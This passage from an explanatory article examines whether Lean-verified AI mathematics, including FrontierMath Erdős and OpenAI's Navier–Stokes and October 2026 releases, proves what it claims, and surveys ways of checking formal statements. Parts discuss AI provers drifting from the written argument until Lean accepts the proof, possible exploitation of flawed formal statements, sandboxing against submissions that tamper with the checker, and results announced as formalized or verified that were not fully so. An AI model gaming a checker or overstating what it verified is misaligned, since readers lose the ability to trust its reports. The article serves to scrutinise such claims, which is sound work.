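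Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The model works on its proof in a separate environment without network access, and only the text of its submission goes to the checker. This is essentially the procedure that the Lean Language Reference recommends for high-risk cases. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

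### What the benchmark leaves on trust

Adamczewski and Bloom write that what remains trusted is the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox. This is a complete list for someone who wants to know whether a submission proves a certain Lean statement. Someone who wants to know whether an Erdős problem has been solved needs a longer one:

| Still on trust | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The kernel | It accepts an invalid inference |
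| Comparator | It misses a difference between the submission and the trusted file |
| The sandbox | It fails to keep the submission away from the check |
| The Lean statements | One of them does not match the problem as written |
| Mathlib's definitions | One of them does not have its usual mathematical meaning |
| Bloom's reading | The question he chose is not the one that Erdős or other mathematicians had in mind |

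The first three rows concern software that every conjecture depends on, so a single serious bug could undermine all the results, but many people use the same software and might notice the bug. A wrong statement undermines only one result, but wrong statements are common. Contributors have corrected 291 in Formal Conjectures alone.

The 50 statements from Formal Conjectures and the 18 autoformalized ones went through different checks. Every contribution to Formal Conjectures needs approval from people who know both Lean and the mathematics, and anyone can point out a mistake later. For the other 18, the benchmark depends on review by Bloom alone. He may well be the best person for this, since he maintains the website and knows where Erdős posed each problem. If the benchmark had the same error rate as the audited sample, nine or ten of its statements would be unfaithful. The true number is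 probably lower, because Bloom chose the problems with care and many of them are famous.

Comparator's second requirement ensures that the submission and the trusted file use the same definition of, say, a graph. If Mathlib's definition were wrong, it would be wrong in both, so this check wouldn't catch the mistake. Formal Conjectures also has 251 files of definitions and results that aren't in Mathlib yet, and some statements rely on these.

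For the few conjectures that a model settles, people can also check the Lean statement by trying to understand the proof. Bloom has written informal accounts of GPT-6 Astra's solutions. If a model had exploited an error in the statement, someone following its proof would probably notice that it had little to do with the original problem. This is a good check, but it relies on the human reading that formal proof was supposed to make unnecessary, and it's much less feasible for hundreds of long proofs than for a handful of short ones.

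The accounts also contain claims that the kernel hasn't checked. Problem 74, one of the two that GPT-6 Astra resolved within the budget, is about graphs in which every part with *n* points can be coloured with two colours after removing at most *f*(*n*) edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could need infinitely many colours, however slowly *f* grows. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for some *f* that grows without limit, three colours are always enough. The Lean proof establishes only that such an *f* exists. Adamczewski and Bloom add a more useful claim, that the argument appears to work when *f*(*n*) is about log *n* / log log *n*. A reader who relies on this has to trust Adamczewski and Bloom's reading of the argument, as with the constructions that Bauer complained stay hidden inside proofs.

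Adamczewski and Bloom describe the Erdős–Sós conjecture, problem 548, in two slightly different ways. GPT-6 Astra proved it in an additional attempt outside the benchmark run. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and enough edges contains every tree with *k* + 1 points, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. In their list of problems, "enough" means at least (*k* − 1)*n*/2 + 1 edges. In their account of the solution, adjusted to the same *k*, it means more than (*k* − 1)*n*/2. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the first version requires three edges and the second only two. The difference is harmless here because the argument they describe proves the second version, which implies the first. But a reader who wants to know which version the kernel accepted has to open the Lean file, which the paper names as the authoritative form of each conjecture.

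By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. The list includes solutions from outside Epoch's own tests, many of them from a large release in which OpenAI published the Lean files for proofs its own model wrote. A listed solution therefore may not have passed Comparator against the statement that Adamczewski and Bloom fixed in advance.

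## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its October 2026 mathematics papers

The checks on FrontierMath Erdős concern whether a Lean statement matches a mathematical question. When an AI writes both an ordinary paper and a Lean proof, readers may also want to know whether the two contain the same argument. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the paper and the Lean proof contain different arguments, although readers might expect one to be a translation of the other.

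### One claim, two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. Its official description allows four answers, and a solver has to prove only one. Answer A is that smooth flows always stay smooth in unbounded space, and answer B is that they always do in a space that repeats periodically. Answers C and D are that smooth flows can break down in the first and second setting, respectively.

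On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal model had proved statements C and D. The fluid in the proof starts at rest. A smooth force sets it moving, and it forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, although its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and finished 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean proof. OpenAI published the paper and the Lean files.

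The paper is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said that the paper was "not written for humans". On the day of the announcement, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guaranteed the proof's correctness. That claim is reasonable for the Lean proof if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but a reader could easily think it also covered the 166-page paper.

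### What the formal statement has to get right

A short summary in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's public repository for the Lean files, describes answer C, which is that for a fluid of any viscosity, there are a smooth initial velocity and a smooth force for which the equations have no smooth solution that lasts forever and has bounded energy.

The official problem has more conditions than this summary. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, from the Formal Conjectures collection, is a separate Lean version of the same four answers. Its definitions give an idea of what a reader of any such statement has to check:

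| Part of the statement | What Google DeepMind's version requires | A mistake that would make C too easy to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Initial velocity | Smooth and incompressible, and fades quickly at great distances | Leaving out "smooth", since no smooth flow can start from a jagged one |
| Force | Smooth, and fades quickly at great distances and late times | Leaving out "smooth", since an infinite push at one point would break any flow |
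| Solution | Velocity and pressure stay smooth, obey the equations at all times and start from the given velocity | Adding a condition that no flow can meet |
| Energy of the solution | Finite at each moment and always below some limit | Writing "below every positive limit", which only a motionless fluid satisfies |

Answer C becomes easier to prove if the conditions on the initial velocity and the force are too loose. It also becomes easier if the conditions on a solution are too strict, because C claims that no solution exists. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, and a velocity of zero meets every condition on the initial velocity, so the conditions on the force matter most for OpenAI's proof. OpenAI describes the technical challenge as making the fluid break down through its own motion, without imposing an infinite force.

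Lean's conventions could also mislead a reader here. An incompressible flow has zero divergence, meaning as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. Google DeepMind's version computes the divergence from derivatives, and Lean sets the derivative to zero wherever a function has none. A jagged velocity could therefore count as incompressible. This causes no problem in Google DeepMind's version, because it also requires the initial velocity and the solution to be smooth, but someone who read only the definition of divergence couldn't know that.

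The Clay Institute has also corrected its own description of the problem. One correction requires the pressure to be periodic in the periodic setting, and Google DeepMind's Lean version includes this condition. The condition makes statement D easier to prove, so a reader with an uncorrected copy of the problem might take it for a mistake in the Lean code.

It isn't clear who outside OpenAI has compared OpenAI's definitions with the official problem line by line. The repository has instructions for checking the proof with Comparator, but Comparator only confirms that a proof matches a trusted file, and here that file apparently also comes from OpenAI. An outsider could derive Google DeepMind's version from OpenAI's theorem, which would confirm that the two groups had read the problem the same way. The derivation should be easy if their definitions agree.

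People have had doubts about Lean versions of this problem before. When someone else claimed a proof in January, Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement behind the claim. He recalled on Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's online chat, that the statement came from a repository that was mostly AI-generated and had many issues.

### Comparing the Lean proof with the paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean proof. They first used a school-level example to show that a Lean proof can differ from the written argument it is meant to translate. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The wrong proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors,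 (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem is true and the kernel accepts the Lean proof, but the original argument is still wrong. In another example, the model replaced a correct proof about matrices with a shorter one.

For Navier–Stokes, the researchers took estimates from the paper and looked for the theorem closest to each one in a fixed version of the Lean files. They describe two cases where the estimate and the theorem differ.

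The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation *N*φ = *F*. Here *F* is a known smooth function of two periodic variables, and *N*φ is the rate at which the unknown function φ changes in a certain direction. The lemma bounds φ and its first *m* derivatives. This requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* in the paper, but *m* + 5 in the Lean theorem. The Lean theorem is weaker because a function can have small derivatives up to order *m* + 4 and a huge one at order *m* + 5.

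The difference comes from the way each proof adds up waves. Any such *F* is a sum of waves, each with a frequency *k* made of two whole numbers. The paper's argument goes like this:

1. If *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are under control, the wave with frequency *k* has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4).
2. Solving for φ can enlarge that wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|.
3. Taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by another factor of about (1 + |*k*|)^*m*.
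4. This leaves (1 + |*k*|)^−3. Added up over all pairs of whole numbers, these sizes have a finite total, because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough.

The Lean proof uses a power of 4 instead of 3, so it needs one more derivative. The paper's version also looks right, but a reader who accepts it relies on the four steps above, which the kernel never checked in this form.

The second difference is in a proof that two solutions with the same starting point must be equal. The paper takes the difference between the two solutions and studies it in a region of radius about *R*. *B* measures how large the difference is there, and *A* measures how sharply it varies. For a certain integral involving the pressure, the upper limits are, with *c* standing for a constant that doesn't depend on *R*:

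| | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Paper | (*c*/*R*) × [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)] |
| Lean | *c* × [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)] |

The paper's bound depends only on *B*, while the Lean bound also contains *A*. Another inequality in the paper bounds *B* in terms of *A*, but not *A* in terms of *B*, so it can't be used to turn the Lean bound into the paper's. The two proofs also split the integral in different places and rely on different standard inequalities.

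Bastounis and colleagues did much of this comparison by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. They also asked GPT-6 Astra, which had written the Lean proof, and it found each difference in about three minutes. But they had told it which result to look at and that they suspected a mistranslation, so it might not have found the differences without those hints. Their method also depends on finding the right Lean theorem to compare. A closer match could exist elsewhere in the files, although every related theorem they cite for Lemma 8.6 needs the fifth derivative.

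Both differences are in intermediate results, and the researchers explicitly make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. This is compatible with the study, but if so, the kernel has checked only one of them.

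### Why a translation drifts

Bastounis and colleagues attribute the drift to how such systems usually work. The AI writes a Lean proof using the paper as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the paper, and if the paper's argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A text may define a number as the smallest *n* for which some equation has no solution, and no program can always tell whether such an *n* exists. For example, *x* + *y* = *n* always has a solution in natural numbers (*x* = *n*, *y* = 0), so no such *n* exists and the definition fails. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the text then defines *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), Lean treats *r*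 as 1 and accepts simple theorems about it, even though the text has not validly defined *r*.

This second result is about programs that must handle every possible text. It doesn't indicate how often a model mistranslates the texts that mathematicians actually write. It also doesn't explain the two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof, which the first explanation fits much better.

### What the Lean proof covers

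OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the theorem stated in the Lean files, under the definitions in those files. It doesn't establish the paper's lemmas or show that the paper's argument works. OpenAI describes the repository as containing "formalizations of the results presented in" the paper, which may be true of the main theorem but isn't true of Lemma 8.6.

Readers who only want to know whether a smooth flow can break down can ignore the paper and rely on the Lean proof, if the formal statement is right. Those who want to use Lemma 8.6 or learn the method have to trust the paper or check it. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that such papers go through the same peer review as any other.

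### The 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, the day the study appeared online, OpenAI published 722 more papers by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results in many areas of mathematics and computer science. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on Lance Fortnow's site, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

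The papers in principle allow a comparison between results that have Lean proofs and results that don't, but the number with Lean proofs is uncertain. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give 42%, apparently of the 372 problems. But the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalized 300 main results. That is 42% of the 722 papers but 81% of the 372 problems, so the 42% may refer to papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third in November. The catalogue on Fortnow's site marks a whole group of papers if the repository has a Lean proof for the group, so a paper in a marked group may not have its own Lean proof.

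OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, and that a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. A later report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

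It isn't clear whether any of these 17 papers had Lean proofs, or whether any of the errors was in a formal statement. The three withdrawn papers probably didn't have complete Lean proofs. If the kernel had accepted their main results, OpenAI could have kept the theorems and replaced the faulty argument, unless the formal statements were wrong too. The 14 revisions are harder to interpret, because a paper with a valid Lean proof may still need a corrected claim or a clearer assumption if its text states a stronger result than the Lean theorem.

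Even if all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean proofs, this would be weak evidence that Lean proofs prevent such errors. The three papers share a single error, so they count as one case rather than three, and since only 42% of papers have a Lean proof, a paper picked at random would lack one 58% of the time. OpenAI also probably didn't choose which results to formalize at random. Results with a gap in the argument are harder to formalize, so they are more likely to be left without a Lean proof.

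The shared error does show how ordinary papers that build on each other depend on trust. According to Infobae, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that the error had spread and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. Another paper in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a program can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. A referee who checks only the 62 pages takes those results as given, just as the judge of one step does with the sub-answers, while a complete Lean proof would have to prove them too.

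### Matching the statements to the problems

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. How hard this is depends on the problem. One of the most important results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for rigging. The central claim could look like this:

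```lean
theorem no_zeros (s : ℂ) (h : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

Someone who knows Lean and the subject could compare this statement with the paper's claim in minutes. (Lean doesn't round 7/8 down here, because the real part `s.re` is a real number.) The Navier–Stokes statement takes much longer to compare, because the reader has to work through definitions of the fluid, the force and the energy. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check of the zeta proof, which is reassuring about the proof but doesn't show what the statement means.

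Some results may have no earlier problem to compare their statements with. Infobae reported in November that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond to questions about this. If the mathematicians are right, a reader can still compare the Lean statement with the paper, but OpenAI's models wrote both. Experts would also have to judge whether the question was worth asking. Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 papers close to his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

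Leech and colleagues report that the model tried about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 claimed as solved are about 9% of them. As with the Erdős problems, faulty problems are probably overrepresented among the solved ones.

### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI set up the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence in September, after mathematicians criticized how it released the Navier–Stokes proof. The group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard, the group asks AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing exercises.

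OpenAI consulted the group before the October release and followed part of this advice. It published estimates of the computing power and figures on how many problems the model had attempted, but it included the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A prompt shows which question the model received, so a reader could compare that question with the published problem, and the Lean statement with both, though publishing the prompts doesn't ensure that anyone will. For the other results, the reader has to work out from the paper what the model was trying to prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve.

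### The state of the claims in November

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the Lean statements with the original problems by the end of November. On 29 November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the results had Lean proofs. Sutherland was concerned about the results without them. He expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

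At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, Buzzard said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job. Hindustan Times connects his remarks with the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Outsiders had nothing to compare in that case, because OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

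The supply of Lean proofs is growing quickly. In September, a group of AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in some 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation had worked. By November, Anthropic's researchers said the same job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. Such fast translation can also help to correct published proofs. Axiom Math says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. All were minor and could be corrected. Readers of those papers benefit only if the formalizers report the errors, because Lean checks the repaired argument without recording what was wrong with the original.

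## Checking that a formal statement means what was intended

As AI systems write more Lean proofs, people still have to compare the formal statements with what somebody meant. The kernel can't do this because it works only with the formal statement, while the intended meaning is in a textbook sentence, a question Erdős asked or an idea in the user's head. Someone could write that meaning in Lean as well, and the kernel could then help to compare the two versions, but somebody would still have to judge whether the second version expresses what was meant. Every way of checking a statement therefore ends with a person or a model making a judgement in ordinary language, though some ways need far fewer or much easier judgements than others.

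### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to verify by computer a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He wrote in *The Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2020) that one part of the proof might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved, and he wanted to be sure it worked. About 15 people translated the theorem and its proof into Lean, finishing in July 2022.

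The theorem is that Extⁱ(*M*(*S*), *V*) = 0 for every *i* ≥ 1. Here *S* is a certain kind of space, *M*(*S*) is a collection of measures on it, *V* is a certain kind of vector space, and Extⁱ is a standard construction that produces a group from two others. The Lean statement takes a few lines, but Johan Commelin says in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, a talk about the project, that it relies on more than 1,000 definitions. For a theorem that is easy to state, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, Commelin recommends reading every definition. Paranoid readers can also check the notation and look for invisible characters, which his team used in some intermediate statements to trigger automation without cluttering the text. But hardly anyone would check 1,000 definitions this way.

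After finishing, the team joked that they could have accidentally defined Ext to be always zero, as they recount in the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment*. The theorem would then be true and the kernel would accept it, but it would be worthless. To convince themselves and others that this hadn't happened, they added five short files to the project. Each proves in Lean that some of the objects in the statement behave as mathematicians expect:

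| Object | What the team proved about its Lean definition | A mistake this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | They form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least one, and every other such field is a copy of them | Any definition of a different number system |
| The spaces *S* | They have the three properties that textbooks require, and every space with these properties counts | A definition that is too broad or too narrow |
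| The measures *M*(*S*) | They match measures defined in a different way | A slip in one of the two definitions |
| The vector spaces *V* | They obey the expected rules, and a well-known space of sequences is one of them | A definition that nothing meets |
| Ext | Ext¹(ℤ/*n*, ℤ/*n*) is a copy of ℤ/*n*, the whole numbers modulo *n* | Ext being always zero |

The fact about the real numbers is especially useful because every field with these properties is a copy of the real numbers, so a reader who accepts the fact doesn't need to know how Lean constructs them. As with the helper definition `Below` in the sorting proof, if the construction were wrong, the proof of this fact would have failed. The reader still has to know what Lean means by an ordered field and a least upper bound, but that is much easier to check.

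The calculation in the last row is a standard first exercise about Ext. Ext¹(*A*, *B*) describes the ways to build a larger group out of *A* and *B*. Two copies of the two-element group can form either the numbers 0 to 3 with addition modulo 4, or pairs of bits. If Ext were always zero, only the pairs would be possible. The team also proved a property that determines Ext completely, but stating it required a concept that Mathlib didn't have, which they had to define themselves.

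No single test would have been enough. The exercise concerns ordinary groups, while the theorem concerns condensed groups, which also carry information about topology. The team also worried that a mistaken definition could make every condensed group trivial, which would again have made the theorem empty. The exercise would not have detected this mistake, but a different example checks for it by showing that the condensed group for *V* contains all the continuous functions from *S* to *V*.

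Tests also can't show whether a deliberate difference matters. Clausen and Scholze limit the size of the spaces they use to avoid problems in set theory. In a comment on *The Liquid Tensor Experiment*, one of the people planning the Lean version wrote that they were "sorely tempted" to ignore these limits and follow a similar theory by Barwick and Haine. The finished version follows that theory more closely, as the Lean community post states. Someone who knows both theories has to judge whether the result is still Scholze's theorem.

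Commelin compares such evidence to recognizing a duck by how it looks, swims and quacks. The evidence makes a wrong definition unlikely, but the team chose the tests themselves and discussed them on Lean Zulip only after finishing the proof. An outsider has to consider which facts are missing from the tests. The team invites sceptical readers to write their own examples.

### A counterexample that took five minutes to check

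In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard checked an AI-written counterexample in under five minutes, because its statement used only definitions that other people had already examined. He describes this in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog.

The counterexample settles a 60-year-old question by Alexander Grothendieck about group schemes, which generalize groups and are important in algebraic geometry. In a commutative group with *n* elements, adding together *n* copies of any element gives zero. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for group schemes of order *n*. OpenAI's model Sol found one of order 4 for which this fails.

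When Buzzard received a 12-page PDF of the argument, he replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a file of 1,076 lines, which another model, Fable, had written. He skimmed it for harmful commands, since a Lean file can delete files on the computer that compiles it. Then he checked that:

- the statement uses only concepts from Mathlib,
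- it says that a counterexample exists, and
- Lean accepts the proof.

Buzzard didn't have to follow the argument in either document. The first check saved him the most work. The statement mentions Hopf algebras, for example, and he trusts that Mathlib's definition is the standard one. The Liquid Tensor team had to write many of their definitions themselves, so their readers couldn't rely on Mathlib for those. Buzzard was also unusually well qualified to check this statement, because he had once spent a week working on the problem. Someone who had never heard of group schemes could have confirmed that the proof compiled, but not that the theorem answered Grothendieck's question.

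An earlier case from the same post shows what reading a formal statement can reveal. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and within a week the company Logical Intelligence had a Lean version of the argument. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning found that this version proved the conjecture false only on the assumption that a deep result in number theory holds. That result takes more than 100 pages to prove, and nobody had yet proved it in Lean. A month later, Sol completed a version without this assumption, in 1.2 million lines. Someone who had heard only that the disproof was "formalized in Lean" couldn't have told the two versions apart.

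### What each kind of check can find

An expert reader can find any kind of fault, including a condition missing from both the Lean and the English, but experts overlook things. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems in Lean. A textbook theorem about vector spaces covers both the real and the complex numbers, by a convention explained earlier in the book and not repeated in the theorem, but the Lean version covers only the complex numbers. ProofNet's experts accepted the Lean version, and other experts later rejected it. Such faults are common enough that *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) left out 31% of ProofNet's problems because other researchers had already found their Lean statements to be faulty. An expert working alone, as Bloom did when he reviewed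 18 statements for FrontierMath Erdős, has nobody to catch such an oversight.

Test theorems can expose a wrong definition without anyone having to read it closely. For the sorting program, a user could add this test:

```lean
example : ¬ SameItems [2, 2, 1] [1, 2] :=
  fun h => absurd (h 2) (by decide)
```

One test of `SameItems` requires that the lists [2, 2, 1] and [1, 2] do not have the same items. Lean accepts the test if `SameItems` counts how often each number occurs, and rejects it if `SameItems` compares sets. But only someone who thinks of repeats will write this test, just as a judge of the lemma about joining lists has to think of [1, 3] and [2].

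Other tests check that a definition isn't vacuous. One definition in Reservoir's *Uniform sheafy Tate rings that are not stably uniform*, a Lean project from number theory, requires something of every member of a collection. If the collection were empty, the requirement would hold automatically, so the project also proves that the collection has a member. In August 2026 its developers narrowed another definition because it covered raw data, some of which didn't describe the intended objects.

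Trying to prove the negation of a statement works best before anyone has proved the statement. A successful disproof shows that the statement is false, and the attempt can expose a missing condition. Buzzard had asked two models to write an exposition of a topic he needed, and he read it without noticing that one claim was false. A company's tool then found an explicit counterexample. But a statement that is true and too weak can't be disproved, so the theorem with Ext always zero would have passed this check, as would any theorem with a valid Lean proof. For such theorems, it is more useful to check whether the assumptions contradict each other, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions is true whatever it concludes. Some systems that produce training data for theorem provers already filter out such statements.

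People who can't read Lean can check a statement by having it translated back into ordinary language. A model that hasn't seen the original English describes the Lean statement, and the user compares that description with the original. This should catch a dropped condition or a misplaced bracket. The main weakness is that the model may rely on names instead of definitions. If it translates `SameItems` as "has the same items", the two English texts match, but the user can't tell whether `SameItems` counts repeats. Replacing the names with meaningless ones before translating would help, as would having the model write out every definition in full. The user would then have more to read, and would still have to trust the model's English.

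If two people formalize the same idea independently, they can try to prove their versions equivalent. This catches slips that only one of them made, but not a misreading they share or a wrong definition they both took from Mathlib. A proof that two definitions are equivalent is strong evidence, because it shows that they agree in every case. The team's result about *M*(*S*) is a proof of this kind.

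Equivalence between two theorems can mean much less, because in logic any two true statements imply each other. For example, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 are enough to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. The equivalence is informative only if its derivation is short and doesn't prove either theorem from scratch.

An example is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A Lean project on Reservoir disproves it, but according to the project's description, its theorem is weaker than another Lean statement, which requires at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Deriving the weaker theorem from the stronger one should be easy. The reverse derivation also exists, because both theorems are true. But it would in effect have to contain the whole proof of the stronger theorem, so someone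 who tried to write it would soon notice that the two statements are not equally strong.

The two versions can also be in different proof assistants. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced in July 2026, Lean versions appeared the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verified the counterexample in another system, Isabelle. This protects against a bug in either kernel, but neither kernel can process the other's language, so a person has to compare the two statements.

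### How well models judge statements

Expert readers are scarce, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison. In one of the largest attempts, *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, examples, exercises and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and recorded which depend on which. They then had open models, much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, translate the definitions and statements into Lean. The best results were 16.7% correct for definitions and 9.8% for the statements of theorems, examples and exercises. For about 700 items with the longest chains of dependencies, the best result was 2.6%.

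"Correct" here means that Lean accepts the translation and a judging model considers it faithful, so the scores are only as good as the judge. To test judges, Patel and colleagues made a second set, MA-Align, with 200 translations that Lean accepts. People labelled each one as faithful or not. The accuracy of some of the judges was:

| Judge | Definitions | Theorems, examples and exercises |
|---|---|---|
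| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 80% |
| CriticLean (larger version) | 80% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with the same prompt as GPT-5.2 | 78% | 65% |
| CriticLean (smaller version) | 68% | 56% |

The two labels are about equally common in the set, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. CriticLean is a model trained for this task, and its larger version produced the scores for the main collection. It was right more than 80% of the time on two older test sets with easier mathematics. GPT-5.2 had an advantage because its prompt included examples from the same textbooks.

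Nearly all the judges did better on definitions than on other statements, though with so few items, some of this difference may be chance. The higher accuracy is also only partly reassuring, because a theorem can depend on many new definitions. A judge that is right about each definition 86% of the time, independently, is right about all of ten definitions only 22% of the time. A wrong definition also usually does more harm than a wrong theorem statement, because it affects every later theorem that uses it.

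Han and colleagues avoid judging by meaning wherever they can. Their benchmark has 178 theorems from postgraduate courses and research. A system receives each theorem and its proof in ordinary language and must write both in Lean. They check the system's statement against "shadows", which are consequences of the correct Lean statement that together imply it. For the sorting program, the shadows could be that the output is ascending and that it has the same items as the input, counted with repeats. A statement passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A statement that requires only ascending output fails because it doesn't imply the second shadow. A statement that adds a claim, such as one about running time, also fails because the shadows don't imply it.

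Any two true theorems imply each other, so this method could approve a wrong statement. In practice, the derivations are written in advance, and about 77% need only a single step, which works only if the statements nearly match.

The strongest system, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote Lean that compiled for 110 of the 178 theorems, but only 20 of those 110 statements passed by both implying all the shadows and being implied by them. Another 20 were implied by the shadows but didn't imply all of them, probably because they dropped a conclusion or added an assumption. Five implied all the shadows but weren't implied by them, and 65 failed in both directions.

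Two mathematicians also judged the outputs of six other configurations, counting only outputs that compiled. Compared with their verdicts, the automatic methods did as follows:

| Method | Agreement with the experts | Share of approved statements that were faithful | Share of faithful statements approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve whatever compiles | 17.8% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Majority of nine votes from three models | 78.5% | 23.5% | 9.3% |
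| Automatic proof of equivalence with the correct statement | 80.6% | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| Shadows | 98.8% | 100% | 93.0% |

The voting models' rate of agreement with the experts is less impressive than it looks, because fewer than a fifth of the statements were faithful and a judge that rejected every statement would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time. Giving three models three votes each didn't help much, perhaps because their errors were similar. The automatic equivalence proofs often went wrong because they compared only the final theorem and not the definitions that the system had written for it.

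The shadows work so well because an expert has already approved a Lean statement as correct, and Lean can compare other formal statements with it. Someone checking whether a new theorem was stated correctly has no such reference. Even an approved reference can be wrong. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference statement, although mathematicians had reviewed the set.

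### Matching a statement phrase by phrase

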